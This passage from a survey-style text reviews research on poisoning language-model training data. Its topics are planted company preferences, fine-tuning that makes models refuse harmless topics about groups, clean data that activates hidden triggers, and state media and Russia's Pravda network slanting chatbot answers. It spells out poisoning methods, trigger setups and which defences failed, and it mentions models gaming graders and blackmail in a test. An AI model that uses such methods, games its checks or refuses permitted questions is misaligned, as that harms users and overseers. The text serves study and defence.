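Graf and colleagues also tested planted comments that carried opinions instead of backdoors. The comments were short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers trained models of five sizes on web text containing traces of these comments, then post-trained them on clean data. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

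The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs of companies. The percentages in the headings are the planted comments' share of the training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001%, before post-training | 0.001%, after | 0.1%, before post-training | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
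| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The planted opinions clearly affected the models before post-training. At the lower share of planted text, 0.001%, the effect grew with model size. Larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted text. This fits the finding that the amount of poison matters more than the percentage. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on roughly 280,000 planted tokens, about as many as the smallest model did at 0.01%, and the effects were similar, at 11.1 and 9.5 points respectively.

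Post-training removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining two or three points may be due to chance, since the test had only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies. When the comments had no labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model kept none of the shift.

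Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models retained the backdoor better. Perhaps clean post-training doesn't remove a backdoor because the trigger never appears, whereas it can change an opinion about aircraft because it changes how the model ordinarily answers questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The trend is mildly reassuring, but the models that Graf and colleagues trained are tiny by commercial standards, so a large campaign might still leave a lasting preference in a leading model.

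Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into better prose before training on them, and planted opinions survive this step more often than crude backdoors do. When Graf and colleagues had an OpenAI model paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, random gibberish survived on about 1% of them, but the claim that one company is better survived on 65%. In nearly half of the cases where the claim survived, the model had dropped the question-and-answer form and turned the planted comment into an ordinary sentence of the article, which makes it harder to tell that a stranger added it.

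### Refusing harmless topics

Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. They pair example requests, such as one for help building a bomb, with polite refusals and fine-tune the model on the pairs. They use the same technique for more ordinary limits, such as keeping a customer service bot from giving financial advice. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used it to train models to refuse harmless questions about men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

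In the main experiment, 1,200 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples targeted one of these subjects. The researchers also included helpful answers to the same questions about other groups, so that the model would learn to refuse because of the group, not the question. Four open models then refused about 90% of questions about the targeted subject and about 2% of other questions. With 2% poisoned data, one model still refused 68% of the targeted questions. Narrower targets took less poisoned data, and 0.2% was enough for a 73% refusal rate on questions about the Democratic Party's health policy.

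Such refusals can harm people who rely on the model. The researchers built a medical chatbot on a model whose training data was 1% poison, and it refused 23% of questions from patients whose profiles gave their ethnicity as South Asian. They also built a hiring tool that summarises a CV before judging it. The tool rejected 27% of suitable candidates who had studied at Stanford, but 2% when the researchers changed only the university.

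This attacker has more power than someone who can only post comments online. In most of the experiments, the attacker does the fine-tuning and publishes the result as an adapter, a small add-on that other developers can download and attach to their own model. Later training on unrelated material reduced the refusals, to between 19% and 27% in one test, but did not eliminate them.

Standard defences did badly. One method discards the training examples a model finds hardest to learn, on the assumption that these include the poison. Discarding half of the data this way removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding at random would have. The researchers think this is because the model had already learned to refuse in its earlier safety training, so the poisoned examples were nothing new to it. In the same tests, methods that look for unusual activity inside the model caught nearly all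 conventional backdoors but almost none of the refusals.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where poisoned data has almost no effect until someone adds clean data. Most people would expect clean data to dilute the poison or, at worst, to have no effect, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through text unrelated to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, to answer only in German, and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users and trained a new copy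 on the mix. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

The explanation they propose is a statistical one. If every training example is a number task for Michael, the model can't tell whether the task or the name calls for German, and it finds it easier to connect German with the task. Ordinary conversations contain no number tasks, so the trait stays hidden. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where *L* is the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

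*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. If *a* is 50, *c* is 1,500, and there are 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The researchers chose these constants to show the shape of the curve, so the near match with 72% isn't a test of the theory. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poison worked by itself in some runs.

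Planted data can change a model's behavior without subliminal learning. Researchers trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete one from an 1838 book. They then added 20,000 examples in which other users get names from the same book that are still in use. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael that sounded like a nineteenth-century writer rose from 8% to 72%.

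A third experiment is closer to real safety work. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of its tasks under an instruction to do so. Developers use such instructions to keep bad behaviour from spreading, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with their invented research mode. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the instruction, not much above its 4.3% before this training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate barely changed under a normal instruction, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the increase.

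The clean data usually has to resemble the poison. General instruction data had no such effect in the number and bird experiments, and only a modest effect in the third. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining, where a close match might be rare. But developers often assemble post-training data from several sources that cover similar tasks. Someone who checks each source separately could approve them all and still end up with a backdoored model.

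### What a reader of the data could find

Anyone who opened one of the documents that Souly and colleagues planted would see that something was wrong. In one, an article about how plants absorb phosphate ends in several hundred random tokens. A careful reader can also catch false claims, but the usual filters aren't designed to detect them. One test comment by Graf and colleagues claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it passed the quality filter.

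A comment that pilots prefer Boeing is harder to judge, because a pilot, an enthusiast or someone running a campaign could have written the same words. Thousands of similar comments posted in the same month would be good evidence of a campaign, so a developer can learn more from the whole collection than from any page in it. Similarly, a single refusal to discuss lawyers looks like overcaution. The bias becomes apparent only if someone already suspects it and compares the model's answers about lawyers with its answers about other professions.

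Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to a text before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. This holds for text that looks wrong and models that visibly misbehave, but a reader would find nothing wrong in the number lists, and a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

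A harmful effect doesn't prove that anyone intended it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, studied a version of Gemini that no one had attacked and looked for the source of its unwanted traits, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They traced these two traits largely to the model that had written the sample answers it was trained on. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the remaining data carry such traits.

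Because the words reveal so little, Graf et al. and Hu et al. recommend paying more attention to where text comes from. Developers could filter comments separately from the article above them, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. These checks would make it harder for outsiders to plant harmful text. They would also remove many ordinary replies to articles, and they can't reveal what the owner of a trusted site wants the developer's models to believe.

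## Chinese state media in web data

Chinese newspapers, both commercial and Communist Party-owned, print articles that the central government has scripted. The government writes them to shape what Chinese readers think of their leaders and institutions. But the articles are also free to read online, where crawlers collect them like any other page, and some of the text ends up in training data for language models built outside China.

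In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace Chinese state media text from newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots. They call the material state-coordinated media and avoid the word "propaganda", which people often use to attack media they oppose. There is so much of this text that nobody had to sneak it past a developer's filters one comment at a time.

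### Scripted news in a public dataset

For samples of state text, the researchers in the first study used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for the same wording in the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

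To compare two documents, they broke each into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated the cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this comes to

*s* = *m* / √(*n*₁*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *m* is the number they share. The researchers counted a match when *s* was at least 0.2. For two documents of equal length, that means sharing a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, from each other or from a common source.

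About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched the state's wording. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the subject. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The state's wording is therefore more common in Chinese web documents about Chinese politics than in the Chinese web as a whole.

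Waight and colleagues wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such data than Chinese-language Wikipedia. For that figure, they counted Wikipedia by web address, which misses copies of its articles on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way they had searched for the state's, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

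Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matching documents share some passages with a scripted article but also contain other text, rather than reprinting the article. Waight and colleagues think that crawlers pick up some of this text from newspapers that have to carry it, but that more of it comes from official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet, often without anyone being ordered to use it.

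This is bad news for one of the defences against planted comments, which was to look at where text comes from. A developer who blocked every known Chinese government and news site would still keep most of the matched documents. (The 12% is probably an underestimate, since the researchers' list of sites is incomplete, but it would have to be a very large one to change the conclusion.)

### Phrases that models can finish

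CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret and may have filtered this material out. The second study therefore tested whether their models had memorised it. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and about 1,000 that are typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real one was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

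Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Models can recite only a little of their training data, so even a few per cent is notable.

Many of these phrases are slogans, such as the formula about taking Xi Jinping Thought as a guide, which opens many official documents. A model could have learned it from a university's website or a company's annual report without seeing a scripted article. To test more directly for training on the articles, the researchers also tried three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted stories that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, so the companies very likely trained on at least some state-scripted news, but the results give little indication of how much.

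### Adding scripted news to a model

A model can memorise a slogan without its political answers changing, so in the third study Waight and colleagues tested the effect of the text directly. They used Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese, and further pretrained copies of the 13-billion-parameter version, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news; unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length; and ordinary web text from CulturaX. They then trained every copy to follow instructions, using only English examples, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether the new model or the original had given the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

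If the extra training had no effect, the new model would win half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of the time. All three sets of documents pushed the model in the same direction, but scripted news pushed it furthest. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, as did the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. The model trained on the same number of unscripted state news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news also answered no and called China a democracy in which the socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

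The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which share some characters with Chinese and therefore some tokens, the units of text a model reads. The effect in English was weaker.

An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that commercial models learn from vast amounts of data in which a small fraction of government text is mixed with neutral and critical writing, whereas this small model trained on little else. The researchers replied that the fraction isn't small on the subjects that matter, as their first study had found, and that two of their three sets of documents were not scripted at all. They agree that the experiment demonstrates only a plausible mechanism. The scripted articles also came near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence, as it did in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. And a short round of English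 instruction training does much less to offset such text than the training a commercial model goes through. The 80% is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. The comparison between the three sets is more informative, because these conditions applied to all of them.

### The same question in two languages

If a commercial model has learned from Chinese-language state media, its answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared pairs of answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English. The researchers had translated the answers into the same language, and the assistants didn't know which was which. On questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, they picked the answer originally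 in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is about chance.

The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more models and countries. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company. There was no clear preference for questions about Britain and the United States, but several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. That fits the theory, because Chinese state media tend to defend friendly governments, but the study didn't test the link.

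These percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable than the other, not by how much. They also don't show which language's answers are slanted. If a model's English answers lean against the Chinese government, a balanced Chinese answer would be rated more favourable every time.

All four models come from American companies. For comparison, the team tested DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must follow the government's rules on what its models may say. Its answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. State text in the training data has a weaker effect than direct control of the developer, but it also affects models from companies that the state has no power over.

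Instead of questions written by researchers, the fifth study used 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The pattern held for all the commercial models. The WildChat conversations also suggest that the slant might spread through text that people ask ChatGPT to write. Half of the political requests in Chinese were for a piece of writing, usually a school essay or a document for work, while 30% were for information or opinions. Some of those essays will end up online, where crawlers can collect them for future training data.

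### Thirty-seven other countries

China has a very large population and one of the world's most controlled media systems, so in the sixth study the researchers tested whether the pattern also appears in 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This threshold excludes languages such as Spanish, where no single government dominates the available text the way Turkmenistan's can in Turkmen. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

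The less free a country's press, the more favourable to the regime the models' answers were in its own language compared with English. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were more critical, perhaps because bad news sells and newspapers there compete for readers. The trend also appeared with other measures of media freedom and with Spanish instead of English as the comparison. With Chinese as the comparison, it appeared in every model except Claude Sonnet. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the trend disappeared, so the languages of countries with less press freedom don't simply make models more positive about everything.

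The trend was much weaker for questions about leaders than for those about countries and institutions, which is surprising because text about leaders is among the most tightly scripted in China. The researchers attribute the weaker trend to Claude's reluctance to judge political figures. That is plausible, but the differences also shrank for the GPT models, where the explanation is less convincing.

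GPT-3.5 and the first Claude Opus were old by the time the paper appeared, so the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on models current in spring 2026. These included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website. For most models, six language models from different companies now acted as judges, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own style. The researchers also began dropping every question that a model refused in either language. This hardly affects GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but it removes a third of those put to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

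Newer models tended to be even more positive about China than older ones when asked in Chinese. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, reports that newer and larger models also complete more of the state's phrases. This is expected, because larger models memorise more of their training data in general.

### Text that is missing

A government that controls the media can influence training data in two ways. It can publish large amounts of its own text, which Waight and colleagues call flooding, and it can stop other people from publishing theirs. Suppose a model reads *F* passages that praise an official and *C* that criticise him. Very roughly, the share of praise it learns from is

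*F* / (*F* + *C*)

With 100 passages of praise and 100 critical ones, the share of praise is 50%. The government could raise it to 80% either by adding 300 passages of praise (400/500) or by deleting 75 of the critical ones (100/125).

The two methods have the same effect on this ratio, but only flooding adds text that a developer can find, count and remove, as the first study did. It also adds stock phrases, which is why models can recite them. Deletion leaves nothing in the dataset for a filter to catch, and a model trained on what remains may never praise the official in the government's words but still produce little about what he did wrong. The experiment with Llama 2 tested only flooding, and the researchers acknowledge that they captured almost none of the indirect effects of state control.

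*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) focuses on the text that censorship removes. The paper defines "sanitized content" as what remains after censors delete or alter text and writers censor themselves, and "censorship bias" as the effect of training on that content. The researchers searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. This count doesn't measure how much text each site contributes, because a site with one archived page counts the same as a site with a million.

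The main experiment uses the two Chinese scripts. People in mainland China use simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script with the same words and grammar, but a language model receives different codes. Comparing the scripts avoids a problem with comparing Chinese and English, where translation can change the meaning of a question. The researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and 500 political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They asked each question ten times in each script.

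Two ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs illustrate what censorship can remove. Asked in simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, farming, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning some tense relations with Han Chinese in recent years. Asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. The first answer contains no slogans and nothing obviously false, so a reader would have to know about the camps already to notice that it leaves them out.

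The paper concludes that all seven models showed censorship bias, but its overall results are more mixed. Ahmed and colleagues counted a model as biased if it failed any of four tests. One test was whether a model refused more questions in either script than in the other. In total, the models refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified, a difference that mainland censorship does not easily explain. Another test used a classifier trained to tell Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia. It rated four models' simplified answers as significantly closer to censored text than their traditional ones, but for the two Claude models it rated the traditional answers as closer.

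The test of opinion is more persuasive. If censors have removed the arguments about a subject, answers about it should be blander. In six of the seven models, answers in simplified characters did express less sentiment, both positive and negative, and the difference was statistically significant in four. But two of those four, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, which censors have no reason to target. This test therefore gives clear evidence for only two models, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All but one of the seven were also more positive in simplified characters about subjects that the government protects from criticism.

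Asking the question in English and requesting an answer in Chinese reduced the differences on some tests but did not remove them. Ahmed and colleagues are particularly worried about Chinese speakers abroad, many of whom left to escape these controls and may encounter them again in an American chatbot. They urge developers to remove sanitized content from training data. This would help against flooding but would do less about missing text, because the remaining mainland pages have been through the same censorship and there would be fewer of them. To restore the balance, a developer would have to add text from places where people could write freely, or give such text more weight.

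Market forces also tilt the data toward state media. State media don't depend on subscriptions, so they can leave their articles open to everyone. Independent newspapers increasingly put theirs behind paywalls, and some are suing AI companies for using their articles without payment. A developer that respects paywalls and copyright treats publishers fairly, but it also unintentionally increases state media's share of the news in its training data.

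### Language, culture or the state?

People who write in Chinese may simply think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English, whether or not the state tells them to. A model that reflected their sincere opinions would produce the same results in the fourth and fifth studies. The comparison between scripts has the same problem, because Taiwan and mainland China differ in much more than censorship. Ahmed and colleagues concede this and say they can't make firm causal claims without knowing what the companies trained on.

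The best evidence that language alone doesn't explain the effect comes from the Llama 2 experiment. Scripted news shifted the model further than ordinary Chinese web text or other state-controlled news about the same events. All three sets were in Chinese, so the difference must come from something about the scripted articles. But the experiment only covers a small open model. Nobody outside the companies can retrain Claude or GPT without the state's text and measure what changes.

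The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press have other things in common. For example, many are poorer and have less text online in their language, and companies may do less safety training in those languages. The test with questions about the United States and China makes it unlikely that a general quirk of small languages explains the result. It doesn't rule out that citizens of some of these countries sincerely admire their governments, or that they have learned not to write down what they think, which would itself be an effect of state control.

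Waight and colleagues accept that each study taken alone could have a more innocent explanation. They argue that state control of the media accounts for all six, while each rival explanation accounts for only some. The referee who criticised the Llama experiment, by contrast, said the findings were to be expected, since models are known to reflect their training data. The researchers answered that this wasn't obvious in advance, because a model uses many of the same parameters for every language and companies train their models towards values unlike those of an authoritarian state, so the slant could easily have disappeared.

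State media control very likely makes American models more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in other languages. How much of that gap it explains is unknown. The sincere opinions of Chinese writers probably account for part of it, but those opinions are hard to separate from the state's influence because the writers grew up reading state newspapers.

Developers could close the gap between languages without fixing its cause. For example, a company could quietly translate every question into English or train its model to answer alike in all languages. The researchers point out that this would remove the gap that lets outsiders detect the influence.

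### Influence without intent

The researchers describe this mechanism as "conceptually similar to training data poisoning", but add that it doesn't necessarily require intent. The Chinese government controls more of the training data on its own affairs than any attacker in the poisoning experiments could, because it can tell newspapers what to print and ban anyone from printing other material. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, almost all of them from before ChatGPT. Their writers were trying to influence people, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

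Like novelists who write about rogue AI, the officials didn't mean to influence models. But a novel's readers know it is a novel, while the officials hid their part in trying to change people's political views by placing scripts in commercial newspapers as ordinary reporting. When a chatbot repeats those claims, the deception reaches people the officials never had in mind. Readers of the *People's Daily* can take its owner into account, but someone who gets the same claim from a chatbot doesn't see who owns the source, which the researchers compare to laundering.

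Chinese state media's influence on language models may not stay unintentional. A study in *Nature* has now reported the effect, which gives any government that reads it a new reason to keep its media free to read, repetitive and plentiful. Russian sites already publish on a scale that makes little sense for human readers. If Chinese officials decided to continue the scripts partly to influence language models, every definition of poisoning that depends on an adversary's aims would begin to apply, even if the articles and the models trained on them stayed exactly the same.

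Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces much of the material on a subject, repeats itself in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. These conditions are not unique to dictatorships. To test the idea on a more benign institution, they looked at childhood vaccination schedules, which health ministries publish in a standard form and many other sites copy.

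They collected official vaccine recommendations from 59 countries in 56 languages, covering 1,128 doses. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose. The question didn't name the country, so the language was the only clue to the country. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact month in that country's schedule.

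To study the influence of national health ministries, the researchers looked at the 487 doses where a country's official timing differs from the American one. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own timing 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time for one with 98%. In several cases a model cited the country's health ministry without being asked. The researchers conclude that institutions other than state media can influence models, and that they have more influence when few people outside their country speak its language.

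The evidence for this is weaker than for Chinese news. When several countries share a language, a model can't know which one the parent lives in, so it would be right less often even if every ministry had the same influence on the training data. The 16.8% figure is also low, and for most doses the ministry's advice had no visible effect.

A much larger influence came from the United States. Across all the languages, the models gave the American timing 65% to 78% of the time. This is partly because many countries use the same timing, but even where the official advice differed, the figure was 51% to 69%. American health agencies presumably weren't trying to reach parents in Tanzania or Croatia. They published accurate advice for American families, other people repeated it, and it became the models' default answer for everyone. If the Chinese case counts as poisoning because of how the text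 reached the models, this one does too.

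## The Pravda network's mass publishing

Chinese officials scripted news for human readers, and language models seem to have learned from it by accident. The Pravda network, a Russian operation, publishes millions of articles a year that almost nobody reads, and many researchers think its operators are publishing them for machines.

The network consists of near-identical websites that repost pro-Russian news. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report from an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. (Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site, is not part of the network.)

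The sites use software to copy articles from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS, along with posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, and to translate them into dozens of languages. They produce no journalism of their own. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), from the US non-profit American Sunlight Project, shows a Chinese-language article that spells the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", a direct transliteration from Russian.

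Most of the sites target a country, but others cover a language, NATO or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. By early 2025 the network had 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions, according to *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In April 2026 NewsGuard counted 370 sites, 286 of them active, according to *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) on the Latvian news site BB.lv.

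To estimate the network's output, the American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. The average was 213.4, the network had 97 distinct sites, and a year has 182.5 such periods:

213.4 × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million

The project's own total is slightly lower, at "more than 3.6 million" articles a year. The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site published over half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the sample left out the United States site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. But the total counts a story again for every site and language it appears in. NewsGuard found 207 distinct false claims across the whole network.

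### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that language models will repeat the claims in it. Its case that the Pravda network does this rests mainly on how badly the sites serve people. They have no search function, photos and videos overlap, and scrolling often fails. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds. At least half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Russian propagandists can attract readers when they want to, as RT's website does with an estimated 14.4 million visitors a month.

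The sites are better suited to software than to human readers. Their operators use search engine optimisation, designing pages to rank highly in search results. *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab's April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, notes that the operators also give crawlers a directory of every page.

This is good evidence that the operators want machines to read the sites, but weaker evidence that they want to influence training. Someone who cared only about search rankings would build much the same sites, because search engines use crawlers too. The American Sunlight Project itself says the operators may also want to saturate the internet so more people see the material, or to make claims seem true by repeating them in many places. Its argument from timing is also shaky, because it dates the network to February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, while NewsGuard dates it to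 April 2022, seven months before the release.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, has given the clearest statement of intent. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He was describing his own methods, though, not TigerWeb's.

Money is another possible motive. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Millions of articles look impressive in a funding request even if nobody reads them. Still, the operators have probably at least hoped to influence chatbots, since reporters and researchers have been telling them since early 2025 that they are succeeding.

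### Why the results range from 5% to 70%

Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test that April, and the figure was 5%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, reported a joint test by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard in which chatbots rejected about three quarters of false claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, reported that two models repeated Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of their answers.

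The tests measured different things:

| Test | Chatbots and answers | Questions | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, each asked neutrally, as if true, and by someone trying to produce misinformation | Repeating the claim, even while urging caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 yes-or-no questions, including 5 of NewsGuard's claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
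| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | 15 recent false claims from Russia, China or Iran, each asked neutrally and as if true | Anything less than a clear rebuttal | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 256 answers | Claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and major outlets hardly cover | Repeating the claim, even while contradicting it | About 70% |

The wording of a question alone can change a chatbot's answer. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots explained why the Ukrainian president had supposedly banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbots to start their answers with yes or no, which makes the claim much easier to reject.

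A third of NewsGuard's prompts (150) imitated a "malign actor", and some of these included instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. Across all prompts, 151 answers repeated a false claim. The 33% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot misled someone who asked in good faith. Four chatbots did repeat a staged story as fact when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump.

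In NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the company defends these prompts on the grounds that some people do use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but reporting the three kinds separately would have avoided much of the dispute. (NewsGuard also sells AI companies a service that guards against false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.)

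The scoring matters just as much. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to contradict it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large, a French model, in 48%. As a share of all answers on false or contested claims, that gives

Claude Sonnet 5: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral Large: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

These rates are still high, but GDI chose subjects on which a chatbot would find little except Russian sources. NPR was also strict, counting an answer as a failure if the correction came too late or was unclear. Google objected that many of these answers gave users helpful context.

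Timing probably explains some of the gap between the two tests from 2025. NewsGuard tests claims while they are still spreading, and notes that chatbots do better once fact-checkers have responded to them. According to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots repeated Pravda claims or failed to respond 52% of the time in March and 24% of the time in May. The companies may also have adjusted their chatbots after the bad publicity.

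The 5% figure has its own weaknesses. Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot the same 13 questions eight times, which measures how consistent the chatbots are but doesn't add new subjects. Three of the questions were about well-known claims that major news outlets had thoroughly debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

Only NPR compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use. Chatbots left false claims completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Switching from search links to a chatbot may therefore reduce exposure to foreign propaganda, at least for English speakers.

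### Data voids

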